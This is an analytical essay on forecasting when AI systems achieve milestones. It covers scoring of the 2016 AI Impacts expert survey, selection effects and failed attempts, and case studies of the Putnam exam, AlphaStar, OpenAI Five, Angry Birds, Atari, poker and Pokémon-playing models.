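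Narrow effort has produced solutions to problems on this list. Feng and colleagues judged that none of their apparently new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were on the level of exercises for graduate students. One problem that Aletheia and other AI systems solved was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. But Adamczewski and Bloom point to three other AI solutions, including a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, that settled famous problems on which mathematicians had written numerous papers. Any of these could count as an AI solving an Erdős problem, so knowing which problem was solved is much more informative than knowing only that the question resolved "yes". Benchmarks have the same weakness when developers tune a system to one test.

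### Which tasks people attempt

The delay calculation assumed that attempts start at random, but people choose what to try. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work that humans find tedious and thankless. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers that made substantive use of AI and identifies 717 records of named open problems. These records are highly concentrated in broadly the same fields of mathematics that already use AI the most.

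AI labs also have good reasons to be selective. A failed project uses up money and staff time, so labs tend to wait until success looks near. They also prefer results that bring prestige or revenue. Beating a world champion makes headlines, and a machine that answers bank customers' calls can make money, but few people would notice a machine that had mastered a forgotten board game. A prize makes an attempt more likely by paying for part of the work. It usually also comes with rules and a judge, which make the later steps more likely.

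Prizes can steer people towards difficult tasks. Erdős often offered money for solving his problems, and the amount reflected how important or difficult he thought each one was. Someone who wants money or glory might therefore pick a very different problem from someone who wants a quick success.

If labs are good at recognising when a task is within reach, the absence of an attempt is evidence that the task is infeasible. Suppose labs attempt a feasible task with 90% probability and an infeasible one with 10%. A forecaster who thought a task was 80% likely to be feasible should lower that to about 31% on learning that nobody tried it. This only works for tasks that labs would want to complete, because the lack of an attempt at a dull task mostly reflects a lack of interest.

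Selection also makes published success rates unreliable. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", since a reader who hears of ten can't tell whether the lab tried twenty problems or two thousand. Even with the full count, the rate would apply only to the kind of problem people chose to try. Their benchmark addresses both issues for its own 68 conjectures, because Bloom picked them in advance and every model had to attempt them all.

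### Effort on one task and across the field

A forecast has to allow for both the effort aimed at a task and the wider research that could make it feasible. If ten more companies decide to build laundry-folding machines, somebody will probably attempt the task sooner, while ten thousand more researchers in robotics and machine learning may make it feasible sooner, even if none of them is working on laundry folding. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argued that forecasters of AI progress should assess the scale and quality of the human effort behind it, for instance in quality-adjusted years of research.

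The median respondent to the 2016 survey estimated that half as much researcher effort would mean 30% less progress across the whole field. AI Impacts pointed out in the question that the answer would be 50% if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, so the median respondent thought extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

Based on the median answer, a task ten years from being feasible would take about 14 years if the field had half the researchers. If the same relationship held at every scale, progress would grow roughly with the square root of effort. Twice as many researchers would speed it up by about 43%, and doubling its speed would take almost four times as many. AI Impacts asked only about halving effort, so these last figures go well beyond the survey question.

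Halving the effort on a single task can matter just as much. In the example above, cutting the rate of attempts from 0.2 to 0.1 a year raises the mean delay from 6 years to 11, but cutting it from 2 to 1 adds only half a year. The size of the whole field therefore matters far more than the number of teams on a task if the task is popular, and about as much if it is neglected.

Respondents thought researcher effort mattered less than the other inputs in the survey. Their median estimates were that 40% of progress would have been lost with half as much work on training data, and 50% with half as much progress in algorithms or if computing costs had fallen only about half as far on a logarithmic scale. When Grace and colleagues repeated these questions in 2023, respondents thought the fall in computing costs had the greatest effect, while researcher effort again had one of the smallest, along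 with progress in algorithms.

These are opinions about how the past might have gone differently, and hard data is still scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models whether AI that speeds up AI research could set off runaway progress. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. The paper concludes that better data on this rate, and on how it responds to research effort, would help most.

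### Failed attempts

The formulas above leave out most of what happens when an attempt fails, but a forecaster who hears about failures can learn from them long before the deadline. After their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try the same 68 conjectures again, with various budgets and settings. It resolved five of them at least once. It resolved two of the five in only one of three attempts, and another in two of four, so a single failure is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. If a model resolves a feasible problem in one attempt out of three, one failure should lower an 80% belief in feasibility only to 73%, and three failures should lower it to 54%.

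Many failures together are much stronger evidence. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, about 57 attempts should have succeeded. The chance must be much lower than that for most of these conjectures with this model at these budgets, although a few could still be within its reach.

Attempts also advance the technology, even when they fail. IBM's team lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him a year later with an improved version of the same machine. Early attempts can therefore bring forward the date when a task becomes feasible. The delay formula treats that date as fixed, so it underestimates how much effort matters. This effect also complicates the excuse that a task was possible but nobody tried, since the task may have been infeasible because nobody had made the early, unsuccessful attempts.

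Others learn more from a failed attempt if the team publishes what went wrong. Tao described AI's results in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If a team doesn't report a failure, the next team may repeat it, and forecasters will mistake a task that several teams have failed at for one that nobody has tried.

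## Scoring a feasibility survey by what happened

By early 2023, some of the predicted dates in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had passed, so Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for its 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. No public record shows when a task became feasible, so he counted the tasks that somebody had publicly achieved with AI.

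He allowed for the year that the definition gives a lab to do the work. For example, if respondents expected a task to be feasible by mid-2021, it counted if somebody had done it by mid-2022. He wrote roughly six and a half years after the survey, so he scored the forecasts for five and a half years after it. The extra year doesn't help with tasks that no lab took on.

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, and was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. He calculated that they would have scored 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, and 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both figures) if they had expected every task 1.5 times later. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened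 to 0.31, which suggests that respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

He thought this should make people trust the experts' other forecasts slightly more. But some of his verdicts were subjective, and skill at forecasting AI a few years ahead may not carry over to decades. He also left out the respondents who had estimated chances for fixed periods, because even the shortest period, ten years, wasn't over. Their median estimate of the chance of a top-forty song within ten years was 27.5%, while the median respondent who gave dates put that chance at 50%.

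### Where the 0.21 comes from

The breakdown below is recalculated from Levermore's table of median forecasts; he did not publish it himself. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the survey's three probabilities, so a task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%.

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Achieved | Total squared error |
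|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his 0.21. About 70% of the error comes from the six tasks that happened despite a rounded forecast of 10%: making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining moves in a game.

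The same rule gives lower scores for the shifted forecasts than Levermore reported, about 0.25 for the sooner version and 0.24 for the later one. The later version rises to 0.27 if tasks that haven't reached their 10% date count as 0%, so he may have rounded differently for that version. The actual forecasts still do best, but only slightly. If he had also counted essay writing and phone banking as achieved, the sooner version would have beaten them, with a score of 0.25 against 0.26.

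### Four tasks at 50%

Of the seven tasks at 50%, the three that counted as achieved were grouping images of unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, and answering factual questions. The four that did not were beating the best players at StarCraft, beating them at Angry Birds, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry.

If all four were feasible, the Brier score would stay at 0.21, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether the answer is "yes" or "no". But the total would rise from 10 to 14, although respondents had expected about 9, and the 50% group would go from 3 out of 7 to 7 out of 7.

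Calibration is the match between the probabilities people give and how often the events happen. About half of a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% forecasts should come true, and 3 out of 7 is as close to half as seven tasks allow. If each task had an independent 50% chance, all seven forecasts would come true less than 1% of the time. The same answers can therefore look well calibrated when judged by what happened and much too cautious when judged by what was feasible, even though their Brier score is the same in both cases.

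Nobody has shown that all four tasks were feasible. A reader asked Levermore how many of them labs could have achieved if they had tried a year earlier. He gave a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two of the four (Angry Birds, Atari, laundry, and beating the best Go players with limited training), but he had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on the estimate. He agreed that checking what had happened was stricter than the survey's question, and called this a weakness of his analysis. If two of the unachieved tasks at 50% were feasible, 5 of the 7 tasks in that group would count as feasible.

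One of his corrections shows how little these verdicts affect the score. Soon after publishing, he changed StarCraft from achieved to not achieved and explaining game moves from not achieved to achieved, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. According to the recalculation, the whole increase came from the second change, because the forecast for StarCraft was 50%, which scores the same with either verdict.

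Part of this comes from the rounding. Interpolating linearly between each task's three dates raises the probability for Angry Birds from 50% to 80% and gives an overall score of 0.22. Counting all four tasks as feasible would then improve the score to 0.19.

The verdicts also matter more as time passes. By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, all four tasks had reached the date by which the median respondent gave them a 90% chance. At 90%, a "no" adds 0.81 to the total score and a "yes" adds 0.01, so the four verdicts can change the average over 32 tasks by 0.10. That is more than the gap Levermore found between the actual forecasts and any of his uniformly shifted versions. If his exercise is repeated at the ten-year mark, the score will depend heavily on whether a task that nobody seriously attempted counts as a failed forecast.

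### Disputed verdicts

The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), with the help of three judges. While preparing the article, he questioned several of Levermore's verdicts in the comments on the post.

Alexander and Levermore disagreed about essays. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the task as writing a history essay for a high-school class that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Alexander thought ChatGPT could obviously do this. Levermore had looked for a complete ChatGPT essay with high marks and found none, and one history teacher had rated two ChatGPT essays below average. Another teacher marked an essay for a commenter and gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade.

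Levermore later accepted that GPT-4 probably met the standard. He kept the "no" because OpenAI had not released the model by his February 2023 cut-off, although he thought its abilities were fully developed by then. A "yes" would have raised the Brier score to 0.24. Both sides agreed on what the model could do and disagreed only about whether the release date should matter.

On transcription, Alexander had planned to answer "no" because AI did not match the best human transcribers. But the survey asked only for the accuracy of a typical human, with a variety of accents and in a noisy environment. Levermore relied on OpenAI's report that its Whisper model came close to professional transcribers. Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording, thought it did worse than a typical person, and would have answered "no". Tests against professionals in good conditions are a poor proxy for this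 task, because they use a higher human standard than the survey did and leave out the noise.

The argument over sorting was about method. The survey's task required a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore counted the task as achieved, citing an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers over three times as fast as a standard routine. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts had doubts about this verdict but later deferred to him. The doubts seem justified, because the algorithm's speed doesn't show that a system learned to sort. Changing the verdict would lower the total to 9 but would not change the Brier score, since sorting was another task forecast at 50%.

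A similar dispute arose over a task that required a system to write Python code for sorting when given only a specification and some examples. Stein-Perlman objected that language models had already seen such programs in training. Levermore took "given" to mean only what the system receives when asked to do the task. If he had accepted the objection, AI would have been counted as achieving less, and the respondents' Brier score would have fallen to 0.19, a better score.

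In his own grading, Alexander counted 11 tasks as achieved, including the essay. Judging by the date at which the median respondent gave each task a 50% chance, he found that respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and he saw no consistent bias. But five tasks in his table had passed their expected date without being achieved: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes of training, and laundry. If some of these were feasible but nobody had seriously attempted them, respondents were not too early on those tasks, and their forecasts would lean towards being too cautious.

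His verdicts were also inconsistent. The article's first table dates the video task to 2021 and transcription to 2022, but its later tables mark both as not achieved.

The 2022 round of the survey gave Alexander a stronger reason to distrust the good result. Its respondents expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although his judges agreed that the program Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. The judges also ruled that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. He suspected that people give a similar number of years whenever they are asked, which happened to be about right in 2016. This problem is separate from the one with feasibility, because a system had actually done these tasks.

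### A second count

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 follow-up survey in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public" instead of when they would be feasible, because public achievement is easier to check. They also counted how many of the 2016 milestones had happened by 1 January 2022.

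They counted two. Their model of the 2016 answers gave an expected count of 3.92, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. For the 2019 survey, they expected 1.65 and counted one.

Their count of two milestones is hard to reconcile with Levermore's ten, even though he checked about a year later. They counted poker and Atari, where a program called Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on the full set of games. Levermore also counted poker but marked the task covering all Atari games as not achieved. By Alexander's dates, poker and three other tasks had been achieved by the end of 2021.

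The expected numbers also differ, with Levermore estimating 9 and Zhang and colleagues 3.92, both for a point about five and a half years after the survey. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and combined the curves, while Levermore used the medians of the respondents who gave dates. The two analyses may also have included different tasks. These differences can make respondents appear to have expected twice as much progress, even before anyone decides what has happened.

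Zhang and colleagues suspected that some language tasks, including writing the history essay and reading aloud like a voice actor, were already feasible when they wrote their paper, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models on them. Such tasks can lack an outcome just because nobody has run the test, even though testing the essay task might take a teacher an afternoon.

### The Putnam competition in late 2026

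The clearest change since these scorings is in mathematics. The Putnam is a six-hour math exam for undergraduates in North America. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35, but AI did so in less than ten.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the exam of 6 December 2025 was a better test. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's system solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. If every solution earned full marks, that is 80 points at the deadline and 120 a few days later. The best human scored 110 and the median entrant 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th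 William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports 11 problems solved within nine hours, which would equal the top human score but took up to three hours more than contestants had. For each problem, the system could also use the equivalent of up to 40 days of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip.

The survey set no time limit, although someone who insists on the human one could reject both results from the 2025 exam. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) adds to the evidence. It describes a harness in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves problems, reviews its work and verifies it over several sessions. With this harness, the model solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, and improved from 112 to 251 of the 304 problems in another test, Lean-Eval. A leading lab could build such a harness in well under a year, so the survey's definition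 covers what a model can do with one, and the Putnam milestone should count as feasible.

Under the 2016 wording, an AI only has to perform as well as the best entrants, so it doesn't need to enter the competition. An official mark does require the organisers' cooperation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agreement with them under which the official jury graded six AI submissions to the 2025 exam, knowing that AI had written them. Axiom's proofs are written in Lean, so a computer can check them without a jury.

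### Tasks that depend on buyers and organisers

The other tasks are harder to settle. The dates in the table below are those by which the median respondent who gave dates saw a 50% chance.

| Task | 50% date | What the 2016 wording asks for | Whose choices matter besides the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 2051 | Match the best human entrants | Organisers, for an official mark |
| Laundry | 2021–22 | Match the median clothing store employee's quality and speed | Nobody, beyond whoever runs the test |
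| 5 km race | 2026 | Beat the fastest runners through city streets with a two-legged robot | Organisers and runners, for a direct race |
| Top-forty song | 2026 | Compose a song "good enough" to reach the US Top 40 | Listeners and chart compilers, for a place in the chart |
| Bestseller | 2046 | Write fiction "good enough" for the *New York Times* list | Publishers, buyers and the newspaper, for a place on the list |

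In June 2023 Alexander counted none of the last four as achieved, but that judgement is too old to settle the two robot tasks in late 2026. Both depend on measurable performance. A fair laundry test needs a robot, a shop employee, identical piles of clothes and somebody to judge the folding. A video of a robot folding a shirt wouldn't be enough, because the task also requires human speed. Street race organisers could refuse to admit robots, but a robot that covered a measured 5 km street course faster than any human has run the distance would be strong evidence even without a direct race.

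For the song and the book, an earlier "no" is even weaker evidence that the task was infeasible. A song can be good enough for the chart and never get there, as happens to many human musicians without a record company or an audience. If listeners avoid songs they know a machine wrote, the chart reflects their attitude as well as the song's quality. A publisher might also sell an AI-written novel under a human name, and then nobody would record the achievement. Success can mislead too, because people may buy the first novel by an AI out of curiosity.

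In 2019, Zhang and colleagues removed the words "good enough" and asked for a song that "reaches the US Top 40" and a novel that "reaches" the bestseller list. This made both questions easier to resolve, but the answers now depended on sales as well as on writing and composing. The 2019 respondents still expected the bestseller sooner than earlier respondents had, by 2034 instead of 2059 when both dates are calculated the same way. Since the criterion had become stricter, their view of the technology must have changed.

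Graders have not treated such wording consistently. The poker task asked for a program that plays "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker, and Levermore and Alexander both counted it as achieved because of matches played outside the tournament. By the same standard, an AI song shouldn't have to enter the chart. A fair test could mix unreleased AI songs with new songs from professional writers and ask listeners to choose without knowing which is which. This would still be a proxy, because people choose differently in a test than when they spend their own money, but the result would depend much less on marketing and on listeners' opinions of AI.

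## Game milestones and where the projects stopped

Games are easier to judge than songs or novels because a match has a winner and doesn't need an audience to judge it. Seven of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts listed in 2016 were about playing games well. For several of these games, a lab later built a program that attracted press coverage, then moved on to other work without testing the program as the task described.

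### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see enemy units only near their own. AI Impacts asked when a machine could win at least half its games against the best human players, "given a video of the screen". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2021.

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced a StarCraft project with the game's publisher, Blizzard, in November 2016. Korzekwa (2019) gives a timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In March 2018, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind still didn't know whether the program could beat the best players. That December the program, AlphaStar, beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, so anyone who settled a question at the end of 2018 on whether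 a machine had beaten a StarCraft professional would have wrongly answered "no".

The January announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the match conditions. AlphaStar played only one of the game's three races, on one map, against an opponent playing the same race, which was not TLO's usual one. It also received a list of all visible units and their properties for the whole map at once, rather than a screen image, while a human has to move a camera to see them.

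DeepMind measured AlphaStar's average speed at 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Korzekwa looked at five-second bursts during battles. AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions a minute in 14 of them, with perfect accuracy. After leaving out redundant clicks, he couldn't say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 450. MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. Korzekwa's comparison is more convincing because speed matters most in battle. DeepMind added a note five days later that AlphaStar's bursts were sometimes faster than those of both players.

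On the day of the announcement, MaNa also won a live match against a version that had to move a camera. That version had trained for seven days, half as long as the one that beat him in December.

DeepMind then made the test harder. Its second announcement, *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019), says the new version could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements, and played all three races anonymously on Blizzard's public server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the final version played 30 games with each race. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three and ranked above 99.8% of players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* gives its record as 61 wins in 90 games.

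| | Matches in December 2018 | Final version on the public server, 2019 | The survey's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | Whoever the matchmaking system picked | The best human players |
| Input | Unit list for the whole map | Overview map and unit list, limited by a camera | Video of the screen |
| Action limit | Loose | 22 in five seconds | None stated |
| Races and maps | One race, one map | All races, the server's usual maps | Not specified |
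| Result | 10 wins in 10 | 61 wins in 90 | Win at least half |

AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in the region, so roughly 135 people were at its level or above it. It won 68% of its games on the server, which would have been enough if its opponents had been the best players.

AlphaStar still worked from data instead of video. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun (*I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*) that AlphaStar only got information that a human could in principle get from the same camera view, but that "it sees numbers". TLO explained that in a close fight it might calculate that it had 32 units against 31.

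DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, which the AI Impacts survey task did not require. A program built only for that task could have clicked at superhuman speed. DeepMind wanted to show that AlphaStar could outthink people, and for that purpose a limit on speed mattered more than video input.

Scientific American reported in October 2019 that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft challenge completed, although AlphaStar couldn't beat the world's best player. Dave Churchill, who researches game-playing AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, disagreed and said AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

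Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes AlphaStar playing visitors at Blizzard's fan convention a few days later. In a forum thread started by franzji (2019), one user cited TLO's tweets as showing that AlphaStar had beaten Serral, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Another replied that Serral had been unable to use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts. This is the closest AlphaStar is known to have come to facing the survey's opponents, but the report is second-hand, the match was informal, and Serral had a handicap.

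### Whether another year would have been enough

DeepMind could plausibly have completed the task within the year that the survey's definition allows, counting from late 2019. AlphaStar was still improving, from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of training to the top 0.15% after 44. The final training run used 12 agents with 32 of Google's chips each. DeepMind could easily have afforded to repeat it, and a year is long enough for eight such runs in a row.

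The video requirement was probably the smaller problem. People with more machine learning experience had given Korzekwa the impression that meeting it was "not out of reach". A lab could train a second program to turn the picture into the list of units that AlphaStar already used. The survey's wording also allowed DeepMind to remove the limit on speed.

The case against is based on the kind of mistakes AlphaStar made. Churchill thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before, and MaNa had beaten the January version by exploiting a blatant error in how it managed its units. Opponents on the public server didn't know whom they were facing, so they couldn't prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games didn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. The best professionals would study its games before a match, and more training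 of the same kind might not have fixed the weaknesses they found.

Letting the agents act faster might not have solved the problem either. In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the action limit made their agents slightly weaker, possibly because the agents practised fine control at the expense of varied strategies. However, the experiment tested them against other programs, and superhuman speed could still be decisive against people.

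DeepMind's internal ratings had also been too optimistic. In January the version with a camera was rated above 7,000 on the lab's own scale, but the October version scored between 5,835 and 6,275 on the public server. The limits had tightened by then, so the ratings aren't directly comparable, but the drop is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from internal tests.

This was hard to predict at the time. In February 2019 Alex Irpan, who writes about machine learning, thought it more likely than not that AlphaStar would beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, even with limits on its speed. In July he expected it to beat everyone on the public server, a forecast he later called "decidedly wrong" in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019). He had assumed that DeepMind only announces tests it is sure to pass.

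By November he had lowered the February forecast from about 55% to 45%, "assuming DeepMind keeps pushing on AlphaStar", and admitted that he had lost track of whether DeepMind was still working on it. That condition turned out to matter more than the ten-point reduction. If he had given DeepMind a 30% chance of continuing, and nobody else a realistic chance of succeeding, his unconditional forecast should have been about 14%.

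Another year of work would very likely have made AlphaStar stronger. We can only guess whether it would have won half its games against the best players, and people on either side who claim they were right have little evidence. This looks more feasible in 2026 than in 2019, because image recognition has improved and the leading labs have far more computing power, but nobody seems to have run the test.

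Later research on the game went in other directions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a follow-up on learning from recorded games, again gave its agents unit data with a virtual camera. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar's 2019 result as the milestone for StarCraft II. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), agents based on language models play against the game's built-in opponents, mostly at difficulty levels 5 and 6. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and were long out of date by then, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

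### Dota 2

The survey had no task for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five players. OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, lost to two professional teams in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

Both sides had to choose from 17 heroes, although the full game had well over a hundred, and the rules excluded some items and abilities that let one player control several units. Most judges would probably have answered "yes" to a forecasting question about whether an AI would beat the world champions at Dota 2, but the answer would have been "no" if the question had required normal tournament rules.

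OpenAI had also trained versions with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and they reached about the level of the top 5% of players. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional standard before the match against OG, and OpenAI said it hadn't had time to find out why. The selection of heroes was therefore small partly because of the match date. After the match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for a few days, and the system won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. OpenAI then ended the competitive project. It had wanted to know whether existing learning methods could master a long and complicated game with enough computing power, and the match had largely answered that.

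Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five received game data directly instead of seeing a screen. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in games between humans and machines, notes that it could read the remaining health and attack value of every unit in sight at any moment. OpenAI Five learned from scratch by playing against itself, but *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when its training began with human games. A criterion that ruled out training on human games would therefore have excluded AlphaStar but not OpenAI Five.

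### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. AI Impacts asked when a machine would play new levels better than the best humans, and referred respondents to an existing AI competition with the same goal. They thought this would be one of the easiest tasks on the list. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2020 and 90% by 2022.

Academics have run the competition since 2012, usually alongside a major AI conference, and have also held matches between the best programs and human visitors. Humans kept winning those matches through the 2010s. University groups supplied most of the serious entries, and DataLab from Prague and BamBird from Bamberg each won the competition more than once. No leading lab is known to have made a serious attempt.

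The task looks well suited to the methods that DeepMind and OpenAI used for much harder games, because there are few possible actions and the score shows right away how good a shot was. The main difficulty is that the levels are new, so a program can't memorise solutions and has to predict how an unfamiliar tower will fall. A lab with a fast copy of the game could train its program on millions of generated levels. That would probably be enough, but a university group with a few students can't show what such an effort would achieve.

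The forecasts for this task have slipped by years. Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) lists a related question on when an AI will play Angry Birds better than the best humans. In November 2025, the date shown for that question was 31 January 2026. Evidently no result had settled it yet, more than three years after the survey's 90% date, though this means little unless a leading lab has seriously tried.

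### Atari games

Research on old Atari games continued much longer. The survey's task was to beat novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of practice, without game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts compared this with DeepMind's original Atari program, which beat professional game testers at 47% of games but needed hundreds of hours of practice.

In 2019 researchers introduced the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives a program 100,000 actions to learn each of 26 games. At the usual rate of one action every four frames, this is just under two hours of play. The benchmark became popular because a university group can run it on a few graphics cards. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% of the human reference score, and other groups have since improved on that score.

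This is impressive progress on learning quickly, but it doesn't show whether the survey's task has been achieved. The survey allows twenty minutes of play, which is 72,000 frames or 18,000 actions, and the benchmark allows more than five times as much. But the benchmark compares systems with a professional tester who had practised for about two hours, and a novice would be much easier to beat.

The selection of games is a bigger problem. The 26 games are ones that earlier learning programs could already make progress on. Researchers usually count 57 Atari games in the full set, so even a program that beat novices at all 26 would have covered only 46% of it. To check the milestone, somebody would have to stop the training after 18,000 actions, run all 57 games and recruit novices. Any of the groups working on the benchmark could do this within weeks, but they get more credit for a better score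 on the standard test. Here the attempts never stopped, but nobody checked the exact milestone because researchers had settled on a slightly different one.

### Poker

The survey's poker task asks only for play "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker, so a machine doesn't have to enter.

In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested their program Pluribus at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker. Over 12 days it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. It won about 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5 even after the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck, so the result was about two standard errors above zero.

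That is good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players at the game they played, but the World Series game is slightly different. Everyone playing Pluribus started each hand with the same number of chips. In a tournament, stacks grow and shrink, the compulsory bets rise and players drop out, which changes the best strategy. Brown and Sandholm could probably have adapted Pluribus within a year, since training its basic strategy had taken only eight days on a single server. But they had already achieved their goal of showing that a machine could beat professionals in a game with more than two players. They kept the code private, partly because people could have used it to cheat online, and Brown went on to work on the board game Diplomacy.

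Even a real entry would have been a poor test. Thousands of people enter the main event, so the best player in the world would lose almost every year, and an amateur, Chris Moneymaker, won in 2003. A literal "win the tournament" criterion would mostly have measured luck and the number of attempts. The words "well enough" make the task about skill, but they don't specify how good a player has to be.

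### Pokémon and general-purpose models

All of these programs were built for one game or trained separately on each game. Another of the survey's tasks was to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, though the system could train on other games first. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2026.

The best-known games played by general-purpose models are the old Pokémon games, in which the player explores a world, trains creatures and wins battles. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges needed to finish Pokémon Red. The company also started a public stream of the model playing, which showed it getting lost. On 2 May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the almost identical Pokémon Blue.

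The two models had different harnesses, so this didn't show that Gemini was the better player. Joel Zhang, an engineer who didn't work for Google, built Gemini's. His software read information from the game's memory and described the map in text, including which squares the character could walk on. It could also call separate copies of the model with special instructions for finding routes or solving boulder puzzles. Zhang kept improving the harness during the run and warned viewers against treating the two streams as a comparison of models.

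A question that asked only whether a language model would finish a Pokémon game by mid-2025 would have resolved "yes". Zhang's run would not have counted if the question allowed only screen images and button presses. A ban on human help during the run would have excluded the first success but not necessarily the second, when Gemini finished again with a fixed harness. The first run took about 813 hours and the second about half as long, whereas a child typically needs a few dozen hours.

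Comparisons between models are more informative when the harness stays the same. On another independent developer's stream, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in about 6,500 steps, while the earlier o3 took about 18,000. Newer models also need less help. Zhang later removed the ready-made helpers and let the model write its own tools, and in late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, with that setup.

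None of this meets the survey's description. Pokémon wasn't a random choice, and the models had probably been trained on many guides to it. They also played for far longer than ten minutes. A fair test would draw games at random from a large set, including obscure or newly written ones, and give novices the same ten minutes as the model.

Metaculus has a similar question about when an AI agent will win Portal 2, a puzzle game, on its first run. In November 2025, its 18 forecasters had a median date of July 2029, and the middle half of their forecast ran from March 2027 to April 2033. That range reflects doubt about the technology, and it should also reflect doubt about whether anyone will connect a capable model to the game and let it play to the end.

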